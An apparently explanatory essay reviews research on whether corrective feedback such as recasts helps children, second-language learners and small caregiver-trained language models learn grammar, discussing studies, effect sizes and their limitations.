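Five children is a small sample. In a 2022 version of their study of irregular plurals, Waller and colleagues note that earlier estimates ran from 10% to 60% of errors. They therefore searched the British and North American English recordings in CHILDES for eight common irregular plurals, and found 2,394 uses by 223 children that someone else had responded to. About 8% were errors such as "mouses" or "mices". Parents switched to a different form after 27.3% of the errors and never after a correct plural. (The 2024 version counts three exceptions.)

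Parents also repeated 16.1% of the errors and 34.1% of the correct plurals. Repetition is a much weaker signal than a recast, since children were already right 92% of the time and hearing a plural repeated would raise the chance that it was correct only to about 96%.

The rate at which adults recast one kind of error may not apply to others. When children left out articles, as in "Lady hat on", Morgan and colleagues found that 35% to 41% of adults' replies supplied an article or a similar word. Missing articles make up a large share of young children's errors, and adults recast only about 15% of errors overall, so they must recast some other kinds very rarely. This is consistent with the similar rates Chouinard and Clark found across four categories of error, because those categories are broad enough to hide large differences between, say, articles and verb endings.

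### Marcus's objection

Responding differently to errors helps a child only if the child can learn from the difference. Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, called such responses noisy feedback because the same reply can follow both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. He complained that nobody had explained how a child would use this feedback, and calculated that a child would have to say the same sentence, word for word, at least 85 times to decide with reasonable certainty that it was ungrammatical.

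A rough calculation, not Marcus's own, shows why the number is so high. Suppose parents repeat 21% of ungrammatical sentences and 12% of grammatical ones. Each repetition then multiplies the odds that the sentence is ungrammatical by 21/12, or 1.75. Any other reply multiplies them by 79/88, lowering them by about a tenth. A child who says an ungrammatical sentence 100 times can expect about 21 repetitions and 79 other replies. Their effects nearly cancel, so a child who began undecided ends up with odds of about 25 to 1 that the sentence is ungrammatical. After 20 attempts the odds would be only about 2 to 1, and few children say the same sentence even that often.

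Marcus also objected that no kind of noisy feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all types of error, although children everywhere stop making these errors. He added that the feedback might be an artefact of how researchers define parents' replies. Nearly everything parents say is grammatical, so when a parent happens to use the same words as the child, the child's sentence was probably grammatical too. Exact repetitions will therefore follow grammatical sentences more often than ungrammatical ones, even if the parent pays no attention to grammar. He concluded that children must have internal mechanisms for unlearning their errors.

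Chouinard and Clark's account contains a reply to the first objection. In Marcus's argument, the child learns only whether a whole sentence got a certain type of response. But a child who says "I saw two mouses" and hears "You saw two mice?" can compare the two sentences. They mean the same and, apart from the pronoun, differ in one word, so the recast shows both where the error is and what to say instead. She also doesn't have to repeat the same sentence, because another with the same error, such as "The mouses ran away", would give her parents another chance to supply "mice".

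The counts for plurals also give a much stronger signal than the one Marcus considered. In the 2024 figures, parents changed the plural after about 25% of errors and 0.14% of correct forms. A recast therefore multiplies the odds that the child's plural was wrong by nearly 190. A child who says "mouses" ten times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one recast, if each error is equally likely to draw one. To learn from it, she must still recognise it as a recast and somehow know that parents hardly ever change a correct plural.

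His point about definitions is harder to answer. A father might say "mice" in a third of his replies about mice, whatever his daughter has just said. A researcher would record his "mice" as a recast if she had just said "mouses" and as a repetition if she had said "mice". The data would show recasts only after errors, even though he wasn't reacting to errors. Real parents may react a little. In the 2022 study, parents used some form of the plural after about 43% of errors and 34% of correct forms, counting recasts and repetitions together. But younger children make more errors, and the difference may arise only because parents echo younger children more.

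When a child says "mouses", her father may reply with a recast, a sentence that uses "mice", without meaning to correct her. She hears the correct word as she would at any other time, except that it comes right after her error. The number of recasts therefore can't show whether correction adds anything to exposure. That depends on whether a child learns more from a correct form when it follows her own mistake.

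### What children do with a recast

Chouinard and Clark looked for signs that children attend to recasts. Children sometimes repeated the corrected part in their next turn, or repeated new information that the adult had added. They also said "yeah" or "uh-huh" before going on, and objected when the adult had misunderstood them. This is good evidence that the children were listening, but most of it shows attention to meaning rather than to grammatical form. A child who says "yeah" to "You saw two mice?" is confirming that she saw them. Only repeating the corrected part shows that she registered the form, and she may just be copying it.

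In 1992, Michael Farrar found that 23-month-olds were two or three times more likely to imitate a grammatical element, such as an article, when it came in a corrective recast than when it came in another type of reply. But they were also three times more likely to repeat their original error after a recast. In the 2022 plural data, children repeated their own wrong form twice as often as they took up the parent's right one. However, that comparison rests on only about 50 recasts, and a child can learn a word without repeating it immediately.

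Recasts are also harder to recognise than "No, that's wrong", which has a fixed form, because whether a sentence is a recast depends on what the child said before it. Parents also rephrase sentences that are already correct. Morgan and colleagues imagine a child who says "He turned the light on" and a parent who answers "Yes, he turned on the light." A child who took every rewording as a correction would give up a correct sentence. To know which differences matter, she would need some of the grammar she is trying to learn. Irregular plurals are easier, since a parent who means the same animals has no reason to replace "mice" with another plural.

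A child who repeats "mice" after a correction may only have added the word to her vocabulary. Morgan and colleagues point out that correction should also lower the share of errors, because a child can start using the right form more often while still using the wrong one.

They tested this on more than 9,000 nouns that Adam, Eve and Sarah used with or without an article, from the children's first articles until they used at least 90% of articles correctly. At first the children seemed to treat articles as optional, sometimes using the same noun with and without one in a single turn. If recasts work as corrections, a child should be more likely to include an article after a recast than after a neutral reply, which only continued the conversation. Instead, Adam used an article with his next noun 23% of the time after a recast and 34% after a neutral reply. Eve's figures were 29% and 37%. When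 the researchers counted only the next use of the same noun within a turn or two, they found no reliable difference for any of the children.

Recasts might also improve grammar gradually. The total number of recasts a child had received did rise as her grammar improved, but Morgan and colleagues point out that anything that accumulates as a child grows would do the same. Once they controlled for time, the only three significant correlations were negative. They then used a method from economics that tests whether one quantity helps predict another later. Higher rates of recasting predicted worse grammar later, both for missing articles and for badly formed questions such as "What that can do?"

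These results don't establish that recasts do harm, because parents may recast more when a child is struggling, and controlling for the child's past error rate only partly removes this problem. Still, these children received many recasts of a very common error, and if each recast had helped much, some sign of it should have appeared. An experiment can avoid the problem because the experimenter decides which words to correct.

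### Saxton's contrast theory

Matthew Saxton argued in 1997 that a correct form has a special effect when it comes directly after a child's error. If a child says "mouses" and an adult immediately says "mice" about the same animals, the child can see that the two words conflict, which gives her a reason to reject her own word as well as learn the adult's. When she hears "mice" at other times, nothing draws her attention to the conflict. Saxton called this the contrast theory. It resembles MacWhinney's account, in which "goed" and "went" compete, but gives the timing of the correct form a much larger role.

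To test the theory, Saxton taught 36 children, with an average age of five, six invented verbs whose past tenses they could not have heard before. The past tenses were irregular, so "pell", for example, became "pold". For some verbs, the experimenter used the past tense first and then asked the child to say it. For others, the child tried first, usually with a regular form like "pelled", and the experimenter answered with "pold". Each child learned some verbs each way, so differences between children could not explain the result.

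The children used the irregular form more often, and made fewer errors, when they had heard it as a correction. Both methods supplied the form, so the result is hard to explain by exposure alone. However, the test measured only immediate effects. Saxton and colleagues found a similar advantage in a longer experiment the following year.

Saxton, Phillip Backley and Clare Gallaway then looked for lasting effects in ordinary conversation. In *Negative input for grammatical errors* (2005), they recorded 12 children, aged two on average, and recorded them again 12 weeks later. For three of the 13 types of grammatical error they examined, children whose parents had corrected the error more at the first recording had improved more by the second. Hearing the correct form at other times, including after the child had used it correctly, had no such effect for any type.

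This fits the contrast theory better than Morgan's results do, but it isn't strong evidence. Ten of the 13 types showed no benefit from correction. With 13 comparisons, one could easily show a benefit by chance, though three would be less likely to. Parents also chose when to correct, so the children who improved may have differed in other ways. The results with invented verbs remain the best evidence that a correction can do more than hearing the same word first.

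### Correcting words children already know

Waller and colleagues suspected that Saxton's lessons, in which the children knew they were learning new words, were too unlike talk at home. They therefore adapted his comparison to a game with familiar words, which they played over Zoom with three- and four-year-olds.

In the first experiment, 59 children helped repair a "dream machine". They began by greeting pictures ("hi geese!"), which showed how many irregular plurals they already knew. Then they counted and named objects so the machine could tell two dreams apart. In one group, the experimenter named the objects before the child did, as in "I remember a snake and some snowmen", and gave no feedback. In the other group, the child went first and the experimenter replied with the correct words. Both groups heard each irregular plural twice. At the end, the children said goodbye to the pictures,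 using the plurals again.

Children made errors on about 65% of the irregular plurals at the start. Those who heard the right form first improved reliably, while those who got recasts did not. By these estimates, a child who began with a 65% error rate would end at about 44% in the first group and 56% in the second.

The evidence for a difference between the methods is weak, even though this result looks like the opposite of Saxton's finding. Only one group's improvement was statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the two improvements differed significantly. In a direct comparison, the interaction between method and time had a p-value of 0.189, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The goodbyes are a fairer test than the game itself, where the children who heard the words first also did very well but had only to repeat what the experimenter had just said.

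Counting may have taken up too much of the children's attention, and the groups may have differed in how much grammar they knew. The second experiment addressed both problems. Children now only had to name the pictures that had moved into a dream cloud. Each child learned some words by hearing them first and others through recasts. The researchers planned to test 100 children, and the 2022 paper gives results from the first 61, one of whom did not finish.

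This time both methods helped. If both sets of words started at a 65% error rate, the estimated rates at the end would be about 22% for words the child had heard first and 28% for words the experimenter had recast. The recast words did not reliably improve in the first round, as one would expect, because the child had to name each picture before hearing any correction.

The recasts may have done nothing, and children who had heard "mice" and "geese" first may have just become more careful with the other words. Waller and colleagues reasoned that, if so, the children who improved most on one set should also improve most on the other. The correlation was 0.06, close to zero. But each set contained only a few words, so the measure of each child's improvement was very rough and could have hidden a real link.

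The researchers conclude that saying a wrong form does harm, which a clear recast can at best undo. This would explain why recasts were no better than hearing the word first, even when they worked. But the experiments do not isolate this harm, because the two methods differed in what the child said as well as in whether anyone corrected her. The children who heard "mice" first also got to say "mice" themselves, while those who received recasts often said "mouses". A third group that heard the words and said nothing would help separate the benefit of saying the right form from the harm of saying the wrong one.

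Ramscar and Yarlett found that children got better at irregular plurals by repeatedly trying to produce them, without feedback and despite making errors. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each error does a fixed amount of harm. They argue that the children had already stored forms like "mice" from other people's speech, and that these gradually overrode the regular pattern. Whether an error does harm may therefore depend on how well the child already knows the right form. In a later experiment by Ramscar and colleagues, the same practice helped six-year-olds but set back four-year-olds.

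### New words and familiar ones

Familiarity could also explain why Saxton and Waller got different results. Before Saxton's lesson, a child had never heard "pold" or said "pelled". A correction supplied much of what she knew about the word, and her error was at most a few minutes old. A four-year-old has probably heard "mice" many times and may have been saying "mouses" for a year. Two more occurrences of "mice" add little to her experience, in whatever order they come, and she may have an old habit to overcome.

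A correction is also easier to interpret when the word is new. A child who has just learned "pell" knows she is guessing at its past tense, so when the experimenter answers "pold", she has good reason to think her guess was wrong. But a child who is confident about "mouses" can hear "Yes, two mice!" as agreement about the number of mice.

The other likely explanation is the purpose of the activity. Saxton's children knew they were supposed to learn the words, so hearing the experimenter use a different word told them something they wanted to know. The children in Waller's first game were trying to count. The second game used nearly the same familiar words but made naming the goal, and recasts began to help. This suggests that attention matters, though the researchers also changed other parts of the design. Even then, recasts worked only as well as hearing the word first, not better as in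 Saxton's study, so the children's familiarity with the words may explain the remaining difference.

Age is another possible explanation, since Saxton's first group were about a year older than Waller's children. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could teach both new and familiar words to children of the same age, and tell only half the children that the aim was to learn the words. They would also have to test the children again some weeks later. Waller and colleagues measured only short-term effects, and they call for studies of new nouns and of how long the learning lasts.

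### Whether children need correction

None of these experiments shows that a child who was never corrected would go on saying "mouses". To test that directly, researchers would have to keep parents from ever replying with the right word, which would also remove much of the child's exposure to it. The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it supports Marcus's position. Parents in the plural study gave no recast for nearly three-quarters of errors. Adam, Eve and Sarah learned to use articles even though recasts had no visible benefit, and Ramscar's six-year-olds improved on "mice" without being corrected.

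Marcus inferred that children must have internal mechanisms that eliminate errors. This seems right, but the mechanism need not be an innate rule of grammar. Ramscar's learning rule is also internal, and it uses the difference between the words a child expects and those she hears.

Correction can still help a child learn sooner what she would eventually learn without it. If she would have stopped saying "mouses" by the age of six anyway, a few well-timed recasts might lead her to stop at five. Saxton's results with invented verbs suggest that this is possible for words she is just starting to learn. With the familiar plurals in Waller's games, she would have done at least as well if the adult had said "mice" before she spoke instead of correcting her afterwards.

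## Do recasts undo habits that second-language learners already have?

Second-language learners are a closer parallel to a pretrained language model than young children are, because they also start with established patterns and then get a small amount of feedback. A four-year-old who says "mouses" has had perhaps a year to get used to it. A French teenager in an English class has placed adverbs the French way for as long as she has been able to talk, and her teacher has a few hours a week to change that and other habits. The parallel is not exact, because her habits are correct in French and she keeps practising them outside class, whereas a model has usually finished pretraining by the time developers correct it.

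### When the first language allows too much

Examples alone can change some first-language habits. No word in Brazilian Portuguese begins with "s" plus another consonant, so a Brazilian who hears "store" and "smile" has direct evidence that English is different. *Naïve English-speaking Learners' Use of Indirect Positive Evidence* (Li and Goad, 2022) contrasts this with cases where the first language allows more than the second. For example, English speakers mark the plural on almost every countable noun. The nearest Mandarin equivalent is the optional ending -men, which goes only on nouns for people, and only when the speaker has particular people in mind.

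An English speaker who adds -men to the Mandarin word for "book" will often hear people talk about several books without it. But she also hears them leave it off words for people, so she may conclude that she hasn't come across "book" with -men yet. Every correct Mandarin sentence is consistent with her rule that any noun can take -men. A child can avoid this mistake to some extent by using words only in patterns she has heard, but the second-language learner starts with the broad rule.

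A learner could notice that some forms never occur. Li and Goad describe two studies of this with different results. Thai speakers, whose own plural marker has fewer restrictions than Mandarin's -men, still struggled with -men at advanced levels. Russian speakers did learn which consonant clusters Dutch excludes, even though Russian allows more of them. Li and Goad suggest that clusters are easier because any syllable might contain one, so learners have far more chances to notice that one is missing.

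Teachers can also tell learners what the new language doesn't allow. Japanese has a type of passive that would come out in English as "I was cried by the baby", and Japanese speakers rejected such sentences more reliably after lessons about them. French speakers put adverbs between the verb and its object, as in "Mary drinks often tea", and hearing "Mary often drinks tea" doesn't show them that their own order is wrong. Lydia White reported in 1991 that young French speakers learned this from lessons that included negative evidence, but had lost it a year later.

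### What each kind of correction supplies

*Oral Feedback in Classroom SLA* (Lyster and Saito, 2010) compares recasts, prompts and explicit correction by the evidence they give a learner. Explicit correction, such as "No, not goed, went", supplies both positive and negative evidence. A recast always supplies positive evidence, but it supplies negative evidence only if the learner realises it is a correction. A prompt, such as "Pardon?" or "Use the past tense", supplies only negative evidence.

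A prompt works only if the student already has some knowledge of the right form. When a student responds to a prompt with "Mrs Jones travelled a lot", she practises the form and her classmates hear a correct example. If prompts work better than recasts, the reason may be this practice rather than the negative evidence (the signal that she made an error).

Researchers disagree about whether correction is necessary. Stephen Krashen argued in 1981 that positive evidence is enough, and John Truscott argued in 1999 that correction can do harm. Michael Long thought that learners also benefit from negative evidence, and favoured recasts because they let a conversation continue. Roy Lyster favours prompts. Long objected that prompts only make students faster at retrieving what they already know, when the main goal is to learn something new. Lyster replied that students also need chances to consolidate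 what they have learned.

Krashen distinguishes the knowledge people use when they speak from rules they have consciously learned. If correction affects only the conscious rules, it should help students find mistakes in a written sentence but do little for their conversation. The effect a study finds could therefore depend heavily on which of these it tests.

### Fifteen classroom studies

Lyster and Saito combined the results of 15 published classroom studies, which covered 827 learners. They measured results with the effect size d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Students who received correction did better than those who didn't, with a d of 0.74. If scores follow a bell curve, the average corrected student did better than about 77% of the uncorrected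 ones.

| Type of feedback | Evidence it supplies | d, compared with no correction | d, compared with the same students before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recasts | Positive, perhaps negative | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Prompts | Negative | 0.83 | 1.14 |
| Explicit correction | Positive and negative | 0.84 | 0.60 |

Students who were not corrected also improved, with a d of 0.39 between their first and later tests, so the last column overstates the effect of correction. Prompts did significantly better than recasts only in that column. In the comparison with uncorrected students, the likely ranges for recasts (0.32 to 0.74) and prompts (0.56 to 1.10) overlap.

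Six of the studies tested both methods on similar students, which makes this a fairer comparison than most. But teachers who gave prompts could choose among several techniques, while those who gave recasts had only one. Jaemyung Goo and Alison Mackey argue that this makes the comparison unfair, because a student who gets several kinds of feedback has more chances to receive one that suits the situation.

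The overall figure is probably too high. Lyster and Saito included only published studies, and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect. Each study also supplied about three of the 43 comparisons behind the average, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 43 separate studies.

The setting makes at least as much difference as the type of feedback. In 2007, Mackey and Goo combined 28 studies of conversation with learners, 20 of them on spoken correction. The average effect size (d) in laboratory studies was 0.96 on immediate tests and 1.20 on long-delayed ones, compared with 0.57 and 0.76 in classroom studies. For recasts alone, Mackey and Goo found a d of 0.96, far above Lyster and Saito's 0.53, and three-quarters of Mackey and Goo's feedback studies took place in laboratories.

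In a laboratory, an experimenter can correct one type of error every time it occurs, often with a single learner. A teacher with a full class will miss some errors and respond to others in passing. Laboratory learners may therefore get more recasts and recognise them more easily, so the gap between laboratory and classroom may reflect the amount and clarity of feedback as well as the setting itself.

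### A replication with no advantage

In one of the 15 studies, Yingli Yang and Lyster taught the English past tense to 72 Chinese university students. Prompts helped more than recasts with regular verbs such as "travelled", but both helped about equally with irregular ones such as "flew". In *Effects of Form-Focused Practice and Feedback* (2023), Mifka-Profozic, Behney and colleagues repeated the study with teenagers in ten classes in Bosnia and Italy.

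The students had four sessions of 15 to 20 minutes over two weeks. In two of them, the teacher read a story aloud twice, and the students reconstructed it in pairs and retold it. Some classes received recasts of their past-tense errors and others received prompts. The control classes did the same activities, so they also had practice and exposure, but their teachers didn't correct the past tense.

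Spoken accuracy rose in every group. In Bosnia, the prompt group used regular past tenses correctly 23% of the time before the lessons and 38% two weeks after them. The recast group went from 24% to 37%, and the control group from 26% to 37%. In Italy, the uncorrected students made the largest gain on regular verbs. Neither site showed an overall difference between groups, in speech or in writing.

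In Bosnia, the recast group gained 22 percentage points on irregular verbs, while the other two groups gained 10 each. This was the one hint of a benefit, but the recast group had started lowest, and the difference in improvement between the groups was not statistically significant.

This seriously challenges the claim that correction adds much to practice, but is a weaker challenge to the claim that correction can add much. The 24 students in the Bosnian recast group received 91 recasts, or about four each, although they could also hear the corrections their classmates received. They had already had more than 500 hours of English lessons. The teachers' training also included answering "Cinderella likes parties" with "Yes, Cinderella liked parties", a recast that is easy to mistake for agreement.

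The comparison between groups was also weak because the researchers assigned whole classes to each method, and the Italian recast and control groups had only 13 and 12 students in the spoken analysis. A good teacher or an unusually keen class could have made one method look better or worse than it was.

### How many recasts, and when

In *Recast frequency and the acquisition of English articles in a computer-mediated context*, Sarandi and Nassaji (2024) varied the amount of correction. They randomly assigned 61 university students in Turkey, most of them Turkish, to four groups. Turkish has no word for "the", and the students often left it out. In video calls, the students read and retold short stories, and a researcher recast their errors. When a student said "Then crow flew to a nearby tree", for example, he replied "the crow flew".

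One group retold five stories and another retold two. A third retold five stories without any correction of "a" or "the", and a fourth only took the tests. The table gives the percentage of articles students used correctly when describing pictures aloud.

| Group | Before | Next day | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stories with recasts | 36 | 72 | 74 |
| Two stories with recasts | 54 | 63 | 64 |
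| Five stories, articles not corrected | 29 | 29 | 39 |
| Tests only | 36 | 40 | 46 |

The two groups that retold five stories make the most useful comparison, because they had the same task and differed mainly in whether the researcher corrected their articles. The group that received recasts gained 38 points over the whole period, and the other group gained 10. Students who only took the tests also gained 10, so retelling the stories without correction seems to have added nothing. Their gain also suggests that some of the improvement in Bosnia and Italy could have come from ordinary lessons and from taking similar tests repeatedly.

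Recasts during two stories worked no better than no recasts. But the students who retold five stories had more than twice as much speaking practice as those who retold two, and the two-story group started with much higher scores, which left them less to gain. The result therefore doesn't establish that a student needs some minimum number of recasts. To isolate the number of recasts, a researcher would have to give every group five stories and recast only some of the errors in one group.

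Earlier studies only partly support the idea of a minimum. Sarandi and Nassaji list several in which about an hour of recasts had no reliable effect, and one in which 11 sessions had a reliable effect. They also cite experiments in which an hour or less was enough, and a study by Lyster in which eight to ten hours of lessons with recasts did little more than the same lessons without them.

A small number of recasts may work better if students can't miss them. In *Promoting grammatical development through multimodal digital recasts in video-conferencing tasks*, Jung and Révész (2024) taught 60 Korean learners to form English questions with words such as "what" and "where". Some heard the recasts, some read them, and some did both at once. All three groups improved more than students who received no recasts, and the group that did both improved most. Students in that group got the same kind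 of correction in a form that was harder to overlook, but they also received each correct example twice.

The best method also depends on what the student already knows. In a meta-analysis of 13 studies, Schenck found that the effect of correction varied greatly from one point of grammar to another. Recasts worked better than implicit prompts such as "Pardon?" for complex features that differed from the learner's first language. This makes sense, because a student can't retrieve a form she has never learned.

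The effect of timing is harder to assess. *The timing of corrective feedback in second language learning* (Li, Ou and Lee, 2025) concludes that correction during a conversation task generally works better than correction afterwards, though several experiments found no difference. Students corrected during a task can use the right form in their next sentence, while those corrected at the end often have no further chance to practise, so the advantage of early correction may come from the extra practice. In a 2024 experiment that Li and colleagues describe, learners who watched recordings of their own conversations with corrections added later still did better than learners who received no correction, and recasts worked as well as explicit corrections.

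### Speech, rules and the passage of time

Lyster and Saito found the largest effects in free speech (d = 0.97) and the smallest when students judged whether sentences were grammatical (d = 0.45). We would expect the opposite if correction taught only conscious rules. But the difference may partly reflect how long the students were taught, since all three studies with more than seven hours of lessons tested free speech and none of the five shortest did. Students who practise by speaking may also do best on a test that requires speaking.

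Sarandi and Nassaji also gave their students a written test in which they had to find and correct mistakes. The day after the lessons, the group with the most recasts did significantly better than both control groups. Three weeks later, the differences were no longer significant, and the researchers say the advantage disappeared. Their averages don't really show that, because the group's lead over students who had retold five stories without article correction fell only from 26 points to 23. With only 12 to 14 students in each group, even a large difference can fail to reach significance.

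Other results don't settle whether correction helps speech more than knowledge of rules. Jung and Révész found gains on both written and spoken tests. A 2022 meta-analysis of 24 recast studies by Ehsan Rassaei found no significant difference in gains between tests of the two kinds of knowledge. Recasts can probably improve speech, but it is less clear that they improve it more than knowledge of rules.

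These researchers use "durable" to mean lasting for weeks. Lyster and Saito counted a test as delayed if it came two to six weeks after the lessons. The average d was 0.84 on those tests and 0.63 on tests within a week, but this doesn't show that the benefit grew, because only ten of the 15 studies included a delayed test. Mifka-Profozic and colleagues waited two weeks, and Sarandi and Nassaji waited three. Meanwhile, students usually keep attending English lessons where they hear and use the corrected forms, so this later exposure may help preserve the effects of correction.

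The main reason for caution about these results is that White's students had forgotten what they learned when they were tested a year later. They had been given lessons about adverbs rather than a long series of recasts, so their forgetting doesn't show that the effects of recasts fade too. But they had the kind of habit that correct examples don't contradict. Most of the recast studies concern forms such as past tenses and articles, which students hear in almost every English conversation. A student who has learned to say "the crow" will keep hearing people say "the", but a French speaker who has stopped saying "drinks often tea" may hear little to remind her that it's wrong in English.

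## Does caregiver-style feedback improve a small language model's grammar?

Researchers can't test whether children need correction by raising some without it. In his 2026 lecture slides, *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback*, Abdellah Fourtassi, a co-author of the reward experiments by Liu and colleagues, explains that language takes years to develop and scientists cannot control a child's surroundings for that long. They can control what animals experience when they study perception or memory, but no animal can stand in for a child learning to talk.

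A small language model can stand in for a child to some extent. Researchers can train it on speech to children, make several copies, and give each copy a different kind of feedback. All the copies have had the same exposure, so if one reliably produces better sentences, the feedback is the likely reason. Recordings of families don't allow this comparison because each child gets several kinds of feedback at once, as Liu and colleagues point out.

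### Turning a parent's reply into a reward

In *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2026) looked at clarification requests. In an example from Fourtassi's slides, a child says "Need some milk", the caregiver answers "Hm?", and the child tries again with "I need some milk." Like a prompt in a language lesson, "Hm?" doesn't supply the missing word.

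The researchers first pretrained a small model, similar in design to GPT-2, on what caregivers say to children. This baseline had learned from exposure alone. They then used real conversations to train a second network, the reward model, to predict from a child's utterance whether the caregiver would ask for clarification. The language model generated utterances, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made the language model more likely to produce utterances that wouldn't prompt a clarification request.

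After this training, the models produced more grammatical utterances than the baseline did. They did no better on standard tests of grammatical knowledge.

The first result is evidence against the view that parents' everyday reactions are too noisy to teach grammar. But this signal is much easier for the model to use than for a child. In Marcus's calculation, a child judges a sentence only from her own parents' replies to it. The reward model learns from thousands of exchanges in many families and then gives each new utterance a consistent score. The model also gets a lot of feedback relative to its pretraining data. In the later experiments by Liu and colleagues, RL ran for up to 6,000 rounds of 1,024 utterances each, or about 6 million scores. A model pretrained on a million words had read only about 250,000 utterances, at around four words each.

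In another respect the model gets less than a child, because it receives only a number and never the caregiver's words. This separates evaluation from the exposure that a recast also provides, which is almost impossible to do with children.

### Which replies help

Liu and colleagues used the same method to compare four kinds of feedback. Their models had only two layers, compared with 12 in the smallest version of GPT-2. At each amount of exposure, from 100,000 to 10 million words, they pretrained three models and ran RL three times on each to check that the results didn't depend on chance.

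The first kind of feedback was communicative, meaning requests for clarification and acknowledgements such as "okay". The second was structural alignment, in which the caregiver reuses the child's sentence structure with different words, such as replying "Mommy eats too" to "I eat". The researchers measured this by labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on, then counting how many pairs of neighbouring labels the two utterances shared. The third was semantic contingency, or how close the reply was in meaning to what the child had said. The fourth was affective feedback, or how warm and approving the reply was. For comparison, the researchers built an idealised reward using a network they had trained directly to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

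They scored the models' output with a classifier from earlier work. For *Automatic Annotation of Grammaticality in Child-Caregiver Conversations*, Nikolaus, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had three people label 4,200 utterances by children aged two to five as grammatical, ungrammatical or ambiguous, taking the conversation into account. The best classifiers trained on these labels agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

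With only 100,000 words of pretraining, the models often produced non-words, and the results were too erratic to interpret. For models with more pretraining, the table shows the estimated change in the probability that an utterance was grammatical from before to after RL. The estimates adjust for utterance length and the number of non-words.

| What the reward favoured | 1 million words | 10 million words |
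|---|---|---|
| Replies that reuse the child's structure | +.077 | +.060 |
| No request for clarification | +.050 | +.031 |
| Acknowledgements | +.017 | +.017 |
| Warm or approving replies | −.038 | −.031 |
| Replies that stay on topic | −.092 | −.061 |

The best reward raised the share of grammatical utterances by six to eight percentage points. The small gains from acknowledgements were not statistically significant. The result for warmth fits Brown and Hanlon's finding that parents' approval doesn't depend on grammar.

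The study didn't train any models with random rewards, so RL itself might have caused part of each change. For example, every model lost reward for utterances it didn't finish within 20 tokens, which could make its output tidier. But RL can't have improved grammar automatically, since two of the rewards made it worse.

Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit of structural alignment to caregivers being competent speakers, who are more likely to reuse part of a child's sentence if it is well formed, whether or not they mean to teach. Marcus suspected that this pattern was only an artefact, but the model results suggest that a learner can use it anyway. However, rewarding the model for structures that adults go on to use gives it much the same information as more exposure to adult speech would, so structural alignment is a less pure case of correction than "Hm?".

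### Why on-topic replies made grammar worse

The researchers expected replies that stay on topic to help, because a caregiver who has understood a sentence can respond to its meaning. They suggest the opposite happened because recasts also stay on topic. A recast has nearly the same meaning as the child's sentence, so the child's sentence gets a high score. Since recasts mostly follow errors, a reward model trained on such exchanges could learn to favour the errors.

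If this is right, it doesn't mean that recasts harm children. A child who mistakes a recast for approval has still heard the correct form, whereas the model receives only the approval.

The harm may instead come from the program that compared meanings, which probably gives most weight to words such as "lion" and "flower", and little to "is" and "the". A model can then earn a high score with the content words alone. The models trained on this reward did use more content words than the baseline, and their errors included "he a lion" and "a big flower red". To test the recast explanation, researchers could remove all recasts from the conversations, retrain the reward model, and see whether the harm disappears.

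### Better sentences, same test scores

None of these caregiver rewards reliably improved scores on BLiMP or on Zorro, a similar test restricted to words that occur in CHILDES. BLiMP uses sentence pairs known as minimal pairs. One of Fourtassi's examples of such a pair is "The dogs in the park are jumping" and "The dog in the park are jumping". The model passes if it gives the first sentence the higher probability, even if it would never generate either one.

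The idealised reward improved both the models' own sentences and their scores on the minimal pairs, so RL can change the test scores of models this small. But Liu and colleagues had trained the idealised reward on sentences from BLiMP and Zorro, along with the correct labels. Although the language model didn't see those sentences during RL, the reward gave it indirect information about the answers. The improvement is therefore an upper limit on what feedback could achieve, and not good evidence that feedback produces a general knowledge of grammar.

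The rewards in the caregiver experiments may have changed which sentences the models produced without teaching them any grammar. As a made-up example, suppose half of a model's utterances are simple ones such as "that is a chair", of which 90% are grammatical, and half are more complex, of which 50% are grammatical, so 70% are grammatical overall. If RL raises the share of simple utterances to 70%, the overall figure rises to 78%, even though the model is no better at either kind.

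The published samples suggest that something like this happened. The baseline produced sentences such as "oh, is that what it looks like?", while the models rewarded for structural alignment produced "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey". Adjusting for length removes only part of the effect, because a short sentence can still be hard. Liu and colleagues reply that a learner who gives up ungrammatical options will naturally produce a narrower range of sentences. They add that the idealised reward led to the least varied vocabulary but still raised the test scores.

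The other interpretation is that the models learned some grammar that the tests don't cover. RL acts directly only on errors that a model makes, and BLiMP and Zorro mostly cover other kinds. In Nikolaus and colleagues' sample of children's speech, missing or wrong articles and similar words made up 18.8% of errors, missing subjects 17.7%, missing verbs 14.7%, and missing or wrong auxiliary verbs 11.4%. Subject–verb agreement, which Fourtassi's example of a minimal pair tests, accounted for 3.4%, and wrong plurals, such as "mouses", for only 0.9%. A model could learn to say "I need some milk" instead of "Need some milk" without scoring any higher on a test of subject–verb agreement.

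Models can also differ in this way without any feedback. In *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2026) trained models of the same design on 10 million words of either speech to children or educational web pages. Each model then completed the beginnings of sentences that children often use, such as "I like to play with my", and another language model judged whether the completed sentences were acceptable.

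| Training text | Acceptable completions | BLiMP | Zorro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 92.8% | 63.7% | 73.8% |
| Educational web pages | 44.1% | 68.0% | 76.6% |

The model trained on speech to children was far better at finishing sentences and slightly worse at both tests. Even when the beginnings came from web pages, it produced acceptable sentences 44.1% of the time, compared with 21.1% for the other model. So a model that fails to improve on minimal pairs may still have learned something useful about producing sentences. But Bunzeck and Zarrieß also found that web-trained models attempt overly complex sentences, so part of the difference may again be that the model trained on speech to children writes simpler ones.

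A better test would use minimal pairs based on the errors that the models and children make. If a rewarded model preferred "I need some milk" to "Need some milk" more strongly than the baseline did, even with verbs that were rare in its own output during RL, it would have learned something about subjects. If RL had only made it produce safe sentences more often, its preference should hardly change. Liu and colleagues call for such tests. Until someone runs them, both interpretations remain open, though the samples suggest that at least part of the gain comes from simpler sentences.

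### Rewards for being understood

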